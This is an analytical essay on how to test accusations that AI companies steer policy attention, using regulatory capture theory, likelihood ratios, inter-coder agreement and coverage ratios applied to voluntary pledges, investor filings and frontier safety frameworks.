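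Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) made a useful start in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* by breaking the popular version of the claim into premises. As they reconstruct it, talk of human extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while pushing for self-regulation, lets companies frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. These effects then distract from the harms AI causes today. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would take attention away from present harms.

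They found the argument largely unsupported. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the worry and the growth in generative AI funding, which rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. Their evidence mostly dates from 2023 and 2024, and one of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development. A bigger limitation is that they tested whether talk of extinction distracts people in general, regardless of who is talking. Even if it doesn't, a company could still use it to steer a particular regulator.

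### The five parts of a testable claim

A testable claim names the actor, the risk it promoted, the risk that lost attention, the forum, and what would have happened without the actor's influence. Suppose a critic claims that one company's briefings led a Senate committee to spend more of its hearings on biological weapons, and less on discrimination in hiring, than it would have without them. The claim would fail if the committee had fixed its schedule before the first briefing. It would be weaker if a similar committee that never met the company made the same change.

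The actor named in the claim matters because AI companies rarely agree with one another. In 2023 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI unit, called for an international body on AI modelled on the one for climate change. Nick Clegg, as Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions. A critic who accuses "the industry" of distracting people from current problems can quote Hassabis as proof and ignore Clegg.

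Scholars made this mistake about the US Federal Radio Commission's 1927 decision not to expand the broadcast spectrum, which they treated as a classic case of broadcasters using a regulator to keep out competitors. Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* recounts that David Moss and Jonathan Decker checked the records and found that broadcasters were split. Some were the strongest supporters of expansion, while radio engineers, manufacturers and amateurs all had their own reasons to oppose it.

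Critics also need to name the risk that lost attention. *Brainrot* (2026) is more specific than most. It names deskilling (people losing abilities that they hand over to AI) and addiction as risks that current safety priorities overlook, and it links those priorities to corporate-led initiatives. A researcher can check whether pledges and hearings mention either risk. But finding that they don't would not prove that companies drew attention away from these risks, because officials may have ignored deskilling long before any company mentioned weapons.

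The choice of forum can reverse the result. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models and signed several about deepfakes and other current problems. The UK government focused mostly on catastrophic risks rather than current problems when it chose the topics for the Bletchley summit.

The hardest thing to establish is what would have happened otherwise. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while concern about extinction was rising. That is good evidence against the crude claim that attention to present harms fell, but attention might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. To test that, an investigator needs a comparison, such as a regulator that the company did not lobby or an agency's plans from before the lobbying began.

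The critic should also say in advance how big a shift would count. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* points out that scholars have no accepted unit for measuring capture, and asks whether a single weakened rule or missed inspection would be enough. Without a threshold, the critic can treat any small change in a hearing schedule as evidence for the claim.

### Four accusations that partly conflict

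People who suspect AI companies of steering the policy agenda usually make one of four accusations. Some think companies emphasize catastrophic risks to hide present harms. Others think companies promote voluntary standards to avoid any law. A third group thinks they promote strict laws because smaller rivals will struggle to comply. A fourth thinks they stress innovation and national rivalry so that governments neglect every kind of risk.

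Critics often make these accusations together, although the accusations partly contradict each other. A company that wants no law should oppose a licensing bill, while one that wants to burden its rivals should support it. If a critic treats opposition as proof of the first motive and support as proof of the second, no lobbying record could clear the company. Economists who study pollution have the same problem. Innes and Sam (2008) list theories in which voluntary cuts deter environmental groups from lobbying for tighter standards, alongside theories in which the cuts lead to tighter standards that raise rivals' costs.

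There is a plausible precedent for accusing a company of using regulation against its rivals. Philip Morris lobbied hard in the 2000s for the US Food and Drug Administration to regulate tobacco, and Wallach finds it easy to tell a story in which the company mainly wanted to keep out upstart competitors, though that doesn't prove the motive. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, warns that AI safety has enormous potential for this kind of abuse, in which powerful organisations use regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. He explores the harms that captured safety rules would probably cause and criticises several proposals for preventing them. His argument about what could happen is a good reason to examine who would benefit from a safety law, but to show that a particular company has abused one, a critic still needs evidence about that company and that law.

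One campaign can also fit two accusations, depending on what a critic compares its result with. *Law Proofing the Future* describes how California legislators rushed through a privacy law in 2018 to head off a stricter ballot initiative, using some language that lobbyists and industry insiders had drafted. In its own assessment, the state expected small firms to bear disproportionately high compliance costs. The companies had weakened the rules compared with the initiative, but compared with having no law, they had ended up with one that was harder on their smaller rivals. The article adds that this could have happened without anyone acting in bad faith, and that the law did expand users' rights.

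National rivalry can overlap with commercial rivalry. *Law Proofing the Future* cites a March 2025 letter in which OpenAI called the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek "state-controlled" and recommended that the US government ban its models. A ban would have removed a competitor, whether or not OpenAI was right about the security risk.

In the news coverage that Birhane and colleagues studied, the most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape and appeals to the national interest. None of the three concerns catastrophic risk. This fits the accusation about innovation and rivalry better than the one about distraction, although the researchers did not design their study to detect warnings used as a distraction.

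The table lists what each accusation predicts. A critic should pick a row before looking at the evidence, and one who claims that a company moved from one row to another should also give the date of the move.

| Accusation | Pledges and public statements | Lobbying | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks hide present harms | Catastrophic risks get far more space than independent experts would give them | The company asks officials to focus on catastrophe and resists rules on present harms | It spends little on either kind of risk once attention has moved |
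| Voluntary standards replace law | Promises appear or grow stronger when a law is close | It opposes binding versions of its own promises and cites the promises as a reason to wait | Its effort fades after the bill dies |
| Strict rules burden rivals | Proposed standards closely match what the company already does | It supports a binding law and opposes relief for smaller firms | It complies cheaply while rivals pay more or leave |
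| Innovation and national rivalry displace every risk | Risks of all kinds get little space | It opposes rules on catastrophic risks and present harms alike | It loosens its own safeguards when a competitor pulls ahead |

### When a pledge makes a law not worth fighting for

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of how companies could forestall a law by restraining themselves first. In the model, the public can push for a law, but doing so takes effort. Once the companies have dealt with part of the problem, a law would achieve less, so campaigning for it may no longer be worth the effort.

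Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that a law would be worth 100 to the public, and that a campaign for it would cost 20 and have a 50% chance of success. If the companies do nothing, the campaign has an expected benefit of 50, so it is worth running. If they voluntarily make improvements worth 60, the law would add only 40, and the campaign's expected benefit falls to 20, which equals its cost. The companies have no reason to offer more than 60. In general, they offer *L* − *c*/*p*, where *L* is the value of the law, *c* is the cost of the campaign and *p* is its chance of success. If the campaign cost 40 instead of 20, they would need to offer only 20.

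We should therefore see companies promise more when a law becomes more likely and less when the threat recedes. Maxwell and colleagues found something like this in data on toxic chemicals, where firms cut their releases as the threat of regulation grew. They measured the threat by membership of conservation groups, which is reasonable. But growing membership may also mean that more customers and employees dislike pollution, which would give firms another reason to clean up.

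Forestalling regulation can even be good for the public. Maxwell and colleagues identify conditions under which self-regulation makes some people better off and nobody worse off, if you count what everyone would have spent on influencing policy.

The model makes it harder to argue that AI pledges are both empty and effective at forestalling a law. An empty pledge leaves the whole problem for a law to solve, so a well-informed public would keep demanding one. The pledge could forestall the law only if people wrongly believed the promises or if reluctant politicians wanted an excuse. Either is quite possible, but a critic would need evidence of it.

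### Explanations that don't involve steering

Sincere concern is the most obvious alternative. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 and has warned about the dangers of AI since. Academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction alongside technology executives. Many people with no company to protect therefore share the concern that critics call a ploy. This makes it more plausible that executives are sincere, but does not show that they are.

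Sincerity and steering can also coexist. R Street Institute, a US think tank, applies the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because the bans brought them customers. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. If this is right, the advocates' sincerity is little evidence about the companies that agree with them. A better test of a company's sincerity is whether it accepts costs to reduce the risk when no law is threatened, or supports binding rules that would hurt its own business.

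A company may also stress certain risks because it understands them best. Its engineers can probably test whether a model helps with hacking more easily than they can predict how many clerks it will put out of work. If so, the risks the company omits should be the ones outside its expertise. This explanation would be weak for a company that sells hiring software but never mentions discrimination in hiring.

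The government may instead have chosen the topics. If so, the list should appear in officials' papers from before they met the companies, and the same companies should accept different topics when another government asks. There is some evidence for the second prediction. The White House commitments of 2023 did not mention copyright, yet most of the first seven signatories later accepted the copyright chapter of the EU code. The comparison is imperfect because EU law already imposed copyright duties on them.

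Governments may want weak pledges for their own reasons. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled schemes in which a government offers firms modest technical help and good publicity for reaching environmental goals. Lyon showed that such schemes may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made a tax impossible, rather than a cheap way to pre-empt regulation, as earlier papers had treated them. A weak pledge with no law behind it may therefore result from the law's failure rather than cause it. But if the companies organised the political opposition, the steering happened earlier, and an investigator who studied only the pledge would miss it.

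Finally, existing law may already cover the omitted harm. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that long-standing rules on fraud, injury and contracts can handle most of what new technology does. If companies reasoned this way, their pledges should focus on harms that the law does not cover. The 2023 commitments fit this only partly, because they left out fraud but included bias and privacy, which US law already addressed to some extent. The explanation is also less convincing from a company that tells courts the existing law does not apply to its products.

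### Carpenter's standard for proving capture

Claims that industry has captured a regulator have the same weaknesses as claims of distraction, and scholars have spent longer trying to fix them. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) argues that a proper case should give an account of the public interest that opponents could show to be wrong, then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's. It should also show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

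Much of the older research on regulatory capture relies on weak evidence. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because it could be made useful to the railroads. Writers have quoted his letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted. An AI executive's email boasting about a friendly regulator would have the same weakness.

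Other scholars began with who benefited. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the US rules on cotton dust once they had complied, and concluded that the firms valued the rules as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rules may have survived through inertia, public support or the general difficulty of changing American law. The economist Roger Noll observed that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Carpenter and Moss also caution against relying on motive alone, citing a P. D. James character who says that every death is suspicious if one looks only at motive.

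Carpenter's chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture* makes a similar complaint about statistical work. Several generations of researchers have shown that policy tends to match what industry wants, but few have ruled out that the public wanted the same thing. This could also happen with AI, since a rule against models that help build biological weapons could suit a large developer and still be a very good rule.

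The public interest is the hardest part to define. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking at the laws a legislature has passed and asking whether regulators have departed from what the legislature intended. That could work for the EU, which has an AI Act. It is less helpful for voluntary pledges in the United States, where companies often make pledges because Congress has not yet decided what it wants.

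Carpenter and Moss also widened the idea of capture to include the weakening of rules, which they call corrosive capture. Older theories mostly described companies that obtained rules to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss suspect that firms unite more easily behind deregulation, which can lower costs for all of them, than behind barriers that help some firms and hurt others. For AI, this suggests looking for forestalling in what trade associations lobby for, and for attempts to burden rivals in what individual companies ask for.

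Almost no case meets the full standard. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the US airline market until deregulation, comes closest, but they call the proof elusive even there. Wallach reasonably describes their definition as exceptionally demanding. A claim of agenda-steering can be more modest, because it doesn't require evidence that the public lost out or that managers planned it. Intent usually can't be shown anyway without internal files like those from the tobacco lawsuits.

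### How much a finding should count

Susan Webb Yackee studied how the US Department of Transportation wrote rules between 2002 and 2005, and inferred regulatory capture from industry's heavy involvement and consistent influence. Wallach objects that her data would look the same if businesses had won the arguments on their merits, so the data can't show which happened.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding favors steering over the best rival explanation. It is the probability of the finding if steering took place, divided by its probability under the rival explanation. A ratio of 1 means the finding favors neither explanation, and a ratio of 5 means it is five times as likely under steering. Multiplying your earlier odds of steering by the ratio gives your updated odds.

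Suppose a pledge covers biological weapons and leaves out fraud. We might expect this 80% of the time if the company was steering the agenda, and also 80% of the time if the government chose the topics. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the omission should not change anyone's mind about whether the company was steering.

Suppose a freedom of information request turns up a government draft that included fraud, with an email from the company asking officials to remove fraud from it. If the company was steering, the chance of finding such an email might be 20%, since most requests to officials of this kind would happen by phone or stay secret. The best rival explanation is that the company honestly thought existing law covered fraud. It might then also ask for the deletion, and the chance of finding the email might be 4%. The ratio is therefore 5, so someone who began with odds of 1 to 4 (a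 20% chance of steering) should move to odds of 5 to 4 (about 56%). If the rival were instead that the government chose the topics by itself, the chance might be 1%, and the resulting ratio of 20 would overstate the evidence for steering.

These percentages are invented, and real ones would be rough judgements. Investigators should write their own down before they search, because once they have seen a finding, it is tempting to decide that it was damning. They should also state which claim they are testing, because the email would be decent evidence that the company tried to steer but much weaker evidence that it moved anyone's attention.

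If the investigator finds no such email, the ratio is 80% divided by 96%, or about 0.83. This lowers the chance of steering only from 20% to about 17%, so an unsuccessful search is only weak evidence that the company did not steer.

Several findings can add up to a strong case only if they are independent. Two newspaper stories about one email count as one finding, and so do three pledges whose drafters copied the same list of risks. The innocent explanations must also be plausible together. If a company needs a different explanation for every finding, they are less likely to all be true.

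## Measure which risks a commitment covers and how strongly it binds

A company can mention many risks in a pledge and still bind itself on only a few. To find out which risks it favoured, an investigator can split the text into obligations, sort them by risk, grade how firmly each one binds, and compare the result with a baseline (an independent distribution of attention across risks). The choices made at each step can change the result, so the investigator should write down the rules before coding the pledge.

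### Split, sort and grade the obligations

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight 2023 commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators to score whether companies had kept them. The indicators use the commitments' original wording. The seventh commitment, for example, became four indicators: empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children.

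In the first commitment, companies promised to test their models for risks in five areas, including weapons, hacking and bias. Wang and colleagues treated coverage of all five as one indicator, so their split would not work well for counting risks. Someone who wants to know which risks a pledge favours should count one obligation for each pairing of an action with a risk category. Testing for weapons and testing for bias are then two obligations, while testing for biological and chemical weapons is one, because both are weapons. Promises that concern no particular risk, such as joining an industry forum, belong in a separate count.

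The investigator then needs a list of risk categories. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes a database of more than 1,700 risks, which researchers extracted from 74 existing frameworks and sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The subdomains include unfair discrimination, environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems.

Some categories on the MIT list overlap. Weapons and cyberattacks, for example, fit under both malicious actors and dangerous capabilities. *Unmitigated?* (2026), which compares the largest companies' own documents with the list, files a passage about weapons and hacking from Amazon's framework under dangerous capabilities, but another coder could reasonably choose malicious actors. Children have no separate subdomain, so child sexual abuse material goes under toxic content, while a child's emotional dependence on a chatbot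 probably goes under overreliance. Before counting, an investigator has to either merge overlapping categories or write a rule for each doubtful case.

The third step is to grade obligation strength, which is how far a clause binds the company that signed it. Three grades are enough for most pledges:

- **1:** an aspiration, such as a promise to advance privacy.
- **2:** a definite action that outsiders cannot easily check, such as testing a model for a particular danger.
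- **3:** a definite action with a date, a trigger or a visible result, such as publishing a report with each new model.

Other scales measure slightly different things. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reserves its top grade of 3 for rules with enforcement. No voluntary document reached that grade, so the grade cannot separate a firm pledge from a vague one. A related MIT project grades documents from 1 to 3 by how extensively they discuss a risk. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), good coverage requires clear references and at least several sentences of description. This helps show what a document is about, but a company can write several sentences about a danger without promising to do anything.

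### Have two people code the text separately

Two people should code the whole text independently, ideally from a copy with the company's name removed. If they often disagree, the result depends too much on who did the coding. Before they discuss and settle their differences, they should report how closely they agreed, separately for risk categories and for strength.

The simplest measure is the percentage of clauses on which they agree. This can flatter them, because two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

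κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Here *a* is the share of clauses on which the coders agreed, and *c* is the share on which we would expect them to agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means they did no better than chance.

Suppose two coders read 100 clauses and decide whether each one concerns a catastrophic risk. They both answer yes for 40 clauses and no for another 40. They disagree on the remaining 20, with each coder answering yes to ten of them, so they agree on 80% of clauses. Each coder answers yes half the time, so by chance they would both answer yes on 25% of clauses and both no on 25%, which makes chance agreement, *c*, 50%. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

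Now suppose the subject is rare. Both coders answer no for 85 clauses and yes for 5. They disagree on the other 10, with each coder answering yes for 5 of them. They agree on 90% of clauses, but each answered no 90% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa falls to 0.44 even though raw agreement is higher.

The same thing happened with real data in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025), where two people labelled sentences from company filings. Their agreement was higher for reputational risk (95.5%) than for legal risk (90%), but kappa was lower (0.75 compared with 0.80). Few sentences concerned reputation, so the two labellers could easily agree that a sentence did not.

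Wang and colleagues reported that their two scorers agreed on 75.6% of 480 decisions, which they called substantial agreement without correcting for chance. Their final scores gave companies credit in about 53% of cases. If both scorers initially gave credit at roughly that rate, kappa would be about 0.51, which researchers more often call moderate. Wang and colleagues plausibly attributed some of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments. Disagreement over a clause's meaning can therefore be informative, since a promise that two careful readers interpret differently hardly binds a company.

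Two coders may make the same mistake, so a high kappa does not prove that the coding is right. Language models add to this problem because a model can misread a category in the same way a thousand times. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* uses language models to classify more than 1,000 laws, standards and similar documents, and the results are still being validated. The map ranked "governance failure" among the most covered risks, but a note warns that this finding is unreliable because the model did not understand the category well enough. Machine coding is useful for large archives, but people can read a pledge of a few pages themselves.

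### Calculate the coverage ratio

The coverage ratio is a risk's share of the obligations in a text divided by its share in the baseline. A ratio of 2 means the risk gets twice its baseline share, and a ratio of 0.5 means it gets half.

The pledge in the table and both baselines are invented. The pledge has 20 obligations, of which eight concern catastrophic risks, eight concern discrimination and privacy, and four concern jobs. Four of the obligations on catastrophic risks have a strength of 3 and the other four have a strength of 2, for a total of 20 points. Every other obligation is an aspiration worth 1 point.

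| | Catastrophic risks | Discrimination and privacy | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligations | 8 (40%) | 8 (40%) | 4 (20%) |
| Strength points | 20 (62.5%) | 8 (25%) | 4 (12.5%) |
| Share in baseline A | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Share in baseline B | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Ratio by count, baseline A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ratio by strength, baseline A | 1.56 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Ratio by strength, baseline B | 0.83 | 1.67 | 1.25 |

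If we only count obligations, the pledge matches baseline A exactly. If we weight them by strength, the pledge clearly tilts toward catastrophic risks, because the company made firm promises about those and vague ones about everything else. Against baseline B, the same pledge appears to neglect catastrophic risks.

The weights are also somewhat arbitrary, since a grade of 3 does not bind a company exactly three times as firmly as a grade of 1. If an investigator ignored aspirations, catastrophic risks would account for 100% of the obligations in this pledge. Publishing the ratio under several weightings is therefore better than defending one.

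Shares and ratios are also less reliable when the numbers are small. In a pledge with 20 obligations, moving one to another category changes two shares by five percentage points each. If a risk makes up only 1% of the baseline, a single obligation of the 20 gives it a ratio of 5. If the baseline leaves out a risk, its ratio is undefined because the calculation would divide by zero.

### Choose a baseline, and know its bias

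Counting entries in the MIT repository gives the most convenient baseline, because the repository is public, broad and already sorted. Neil Thompson, one of its creators, suggested a similar use in ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. He hoped to notice if everyone focused on one type of risk while overlooking others "of similar importance". However, the count reflects how often authors list a risk rather than how important it is, since a danger that could kill millions and a common nuisance each add one entry.

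The repository also changes with what researchers publish. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), it began in August 2024 with about 770 risks from 43 frameworks. It gained nine frameworks in December 2025, including a paper solely about catastrophic risks and the UK government's discussion paper for the 2023 Bletchley summit. If companies influenced the thinking behind that summit, the baseline would already include some of their steering.

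Investigators should also count the repository's entries, not its subdomains. Three of the 24 subdomains deal with discrimination and toxic content, but only one covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. A baseline that weighted subdomains equally would therefore make almost any pledge about weapons look excessive.

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), draws on more than 100 experts and gives more evidence about each risk. It has eight sections on risks: criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs, and threats to human autonomy. It covers only risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly because other assessments deal with broader concerns. It therefore leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which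 the 2025 edition covered.

An investigator who used only the 2026 edition would therefore treat any promise about privacy as unexpected, while one who used the 2025 edition might find that the same promise covered privacy too briefly. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the organisations that reviewed the 2026 edition, although the writers had full discretion over the text.

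Surveys of the public are further removed from both companies and specialists, and their bias comes mainly from the questions and the news. People can only rank the risks that a pollster offers them, and they may worry about biological weapons because an AI executive recently warned about them on television. Many surveys also ask how worried people are about each risk separately, so the answers do not add up to 100% and cannot be used directly as shares. A better survey would ask people to divide a fixed budget among the risks, preferably before the companies started their campaign.

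Existing laws are a flawed baseline because they are partly the result of lobbying. If companies had successfully steered legislators, their pledges would closely match the laws. The MIT map also has gaps, since most of its documents come from the United States and the archive behind it typically excludes general laws that also apply to AI, such as laws against fraud. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* lists the welfare of AI systems, risks from many AI systems interacting, and the devaluation of human effort among the least covered risks. Such mapping is useful for tracking what governments pay attention to, but it is a poor guide to what they would have done without the companies.

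No baseline is neutral, so an investigator should pick at least two with different biases before coding the pledge. If a risk's ratio is high under all of them, the tilt is probably real. If it is high under only some, the dispute is about how much attention the risk deserves, and more careful coding of the pledge won't settle it.

### What companies tell their investors

Annual reports to investors offer a more unusual baseline. Public companies in the United States must file a 10-K each year, which includes a section on the most significant risks to their business or securities. A company that misleads investors there can face lawsuits, enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission and criminal charges, so its lawyers have good reason to take the section seriously, whereas nobody can fine a company for leaving a risk out of a voluntary pledge.

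Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 of these filings from over 7,000 companies, covering 2020 to 2024. They used keywords such as "machine learning" and "chatbot", and found about 110,000 matches. When they checked a random sample of 385 matches, only two were unrelated to AI. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% to 43% over the period. In 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business.

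The researchers then read the 2024 filings of 50 companies more closely: 20 chosen at random, the 10 largest technology companies, and 20 that had mentioned AI as a risk for the first time that year without presenting it as part of their business. After removing sentences that described no risk, they labelled each of the remaining 444 as legal, competitive, reputational or societal, and used the MIT categories to sort the societal ones.

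Companies wrote mostly about risks to themselves. The average filing had 11 sentences on legal risks and 8 on competition, but only 5 on risks to society. Among the risks to society, misuse by outsiders and privacy or security failures were the most common themes. The researchers found nothing about environmental harm, workers losing their jobs to AI, or AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were all in the sample, and all five have published frameworks for dealing with dangerous capabilities. They may seem not to believe their own warnings about catastrophe, because they would presumably warn their shareholders if they thought a disaster was likely.

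I don't think the filings show this. The law requires companies to disclose risks that matter to the company or its securities, and a harm can be terrible for the public without costing shareholders much. Lawyers may also discourage executives from describing their own products' defects in a document that plaintiffs will read. The technology companies tended to attribute societal risks to misuse by third parties, which fits that explanation. And because the MIT categories overlap, the coders may have classified some cyberattack risks under malicious actors instead of dangerous capabilities.

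The same bias makes filings a poor general baseline. Catastrophic risks and jobs would each have a share of zero, so neither would have a coverage ratio. OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded in those years and filed no 10-Ks. Filings are more useful for checking one company against itself. If a company warns investors every year about lawsuits over training data, for instance, it cannot plausibly claim it left copyright out of its pledge because nobody there had thought of it.

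### The White House commitments put bias beside weapons

The next table applies the three-point scale to the main risks in the 2023 White House commitments. A second coder might well change a grade or two.

| Risk | What the companies promised | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, hacking and self-replication | Give each "significant attention" when testing major new models | 2 |
| Weapons, hacking and other dangerous capabilities | Publish safety evaluations, as far as disclosure is responsible | 2 |
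| Bias and discrimination | Give it significant attention when testing major new models | 2 |
| Bias and discrimination | Discuss it in a public report on each significant new model | 3 |
| Bias and discrimination | Prioritise research on avoiding it | 1 |
| Deceptive audio and images | Develop watermarks or similar labels, and tools to recognise their own content | 3 |
| Privacy | Prioritise research on it and "commit generally" to advancing it | 1 |
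| Harm to children | "Commit generally" to protecting them | 1 |

The companies mentioned bias often, and they also bound themselves at least as firmly on bias as on weapons, since their promise to report on bias has no exception for sensitive information.

Privacy and children fared much worse. Wang and colleagues ask what would count as satisfactory progress on privacy, and point out that a company could protect children either by blocking the generation of abusive images or by monitoring how young children use its chatbot. A list of the pledge's topics would not show how vague it is on both.

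### The frontier frameworks are much narrower

The frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit in 2024 cover far fewer subjects. Bengio and colleagues list the risks in 12 of them. Eleven include biological or chemical weapons, and eleven include hacking or malware, although Anthropic's framework listed cyber operations as still under assessment. Nine include some form of AI autonomy, such as models that escape control or automate AI research. Only Nvidia and Cohere list discrimination, and only Cohere lists child sexual exploitation. None lists privacy, fraud, job losses or copyright.

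METR describes Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions because their frameworks emphasise risks in particular domains rather than only catastrophic risks. The general focus on catastrophic risks seems to have lasted. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that nearly all published frameworks set triggers for hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

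SaferAI, a group that evaluates how AI companies manage risk, has published the most detailed scoring of these documents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the same 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% to 100%. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, Cohere had the lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best-scoring company on every criterion would have scored 54%. The grading used standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop them, so low scores are not very surprising.

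This system scores a company higher for saying it "will" do something than for saying it "may consider" it. Most companies used discretionary phrases like "may consider" for major decisions such as pausing development. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, partly because Google relied more on discretionary language. Strength of wording is worth measuring, but a company with stronger wording is not necessarily more careful. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers a broader range of safety practices, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%.

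One criterion is whether a framework covers the main risks in the literature. OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 75% on it. Anthropic, xAI and Magic scored 50%, Cohere scored 10%, and the other six companies scored 25%. Stelling and colleagues refer to broad sources, including the MIT repository, but for chatbots they reduce the list to four risks: hacking, weapons, manipulation, and loss of control through automated AI research. The scores therefore don't measure the share of all AI risks that a company covers. A company could get full marks without mentioning discrimination or privacy, while Cohere, which lists discrimination and child sexual exploitation, got the lowest mark.

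That is reasonable for an evaluation of how companies manage catastrophic risks. But the score is not evidence that a company has covered the risks that matter, because the evaluators started with much the same idea of which risks matter as the companies did.

Another criterion is more useful for detecting steering because it measures whether companies explain why they leave risks out. It follows a standard that *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapted from established risk management. Under this standard, a developer should exclude a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and should document the reason. On this criterion, OpenAI scored 50%, Anthropic and G42 each scored 25%, and every other company scored 10% or less.

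OpenAI and Meta publish tests for including a risk, such as whether the harm would be severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Stelling and colleagues criticize both companies for not explaining why the risks they excluded fail these tests. The tests are also biased against harms that build up slowly, such as job losses. An investigator could ask when each company adopted its tests and whether it had already decided which risks to cover.

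The scoring has some weaknesses. Researchers reviewed each other's scores, but they did not have two people score everything independently and publish their agreement as a kappa. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework, which came third overall. The evaluation also covers an Anthropic policy from May 2025 that the company replaced in February 2026.

*Most AI governance doesn't govern* uses a much wider list of risks, grading 21 laws, declarations and company policies against 29 risks on a scale from 0 to 3. Anthropic's policy and Google DeepMind's framework both score 2.3 on keeping AI systems aligned and under control, compared with 1.3 for the EU's AI Act. On economic risks, Anthropic scores 0.3 and Google DeepMind 0.0. According to the post, companies do well on risks that overlap with their commercial interests and badly on risks they contribute to, such as market concentration.

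But the average for economic risks across all 21 documents is 0.30, so Anthropic is exactly average, and governments mostly neglect the subject too. The post's less sinister explanation for this wider pattern is that people write rules for problems they already have the tools to address. An AI company can test its own models, while dealing with unemployment would take labour ministries and schools. Both explanations predict the same scores. One person did the scoring, so there is no measure of agreement between scorers, although the excerpts and the reasons for the scores are public.

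### Count everything a company has written, then see what it takes to regulators

The Seoul commitments called for company plans to deal with severe risks, so defenders of the frameworks have a good case that it's unfair to fault companies for leaving out ordinary ones. The omission doesn't mean companies are hiding ordinary risks, since they may deal with these elsewhere, and some clearly do. Under Microsoft's framework, for example, lower-risk models go through a separate Responsible AI Program.

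The reply is weaker when governments build laws on the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and that signatories of the EU's code of practice must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. A risk covered only by a company's ordinary policies may not be subject to this kind of enforcement. But legislators chose to write laws about severe risks, and an investigator would need to show that companies influenced that choice.

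The fairest approach is to code all of a company's policies, including its rules for users, privacy commitments, child safety policies and reports on individual models. SaferAI's first evaluation, in 2024, covered all public documents, but the group later restricted itself to frameworks. It gave two reasons: large companies publish more, which could give them an advantage, and a report on one model may describe something the company did once instead of a lasting commitment. Measuring shares of a company's commitments instead of totals reduces the first problem, and leaving out descriptions of past work mostly solves the second.

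Coding everything also gives the investigator another baseline, the company's own behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that catastrophic risks account for 30% of the obligations in all of a company's policies but 70% of what it raises with regulators, a ratio of about 2.3. This comparison doesn't require anyone to agree on how much attention catastrophic risks deserve. The gap is also harder to explain by saying that the company only understands catastrophic risks, since it has written plenty of rules about others.

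However, a company may have written about catastrophic risks only because the regulator asked about them, as in a consultation on biological weapons. The investigator should therefore separate the subjects the company raised itself from those it was asked about, and calculate the ratio only for the first group.

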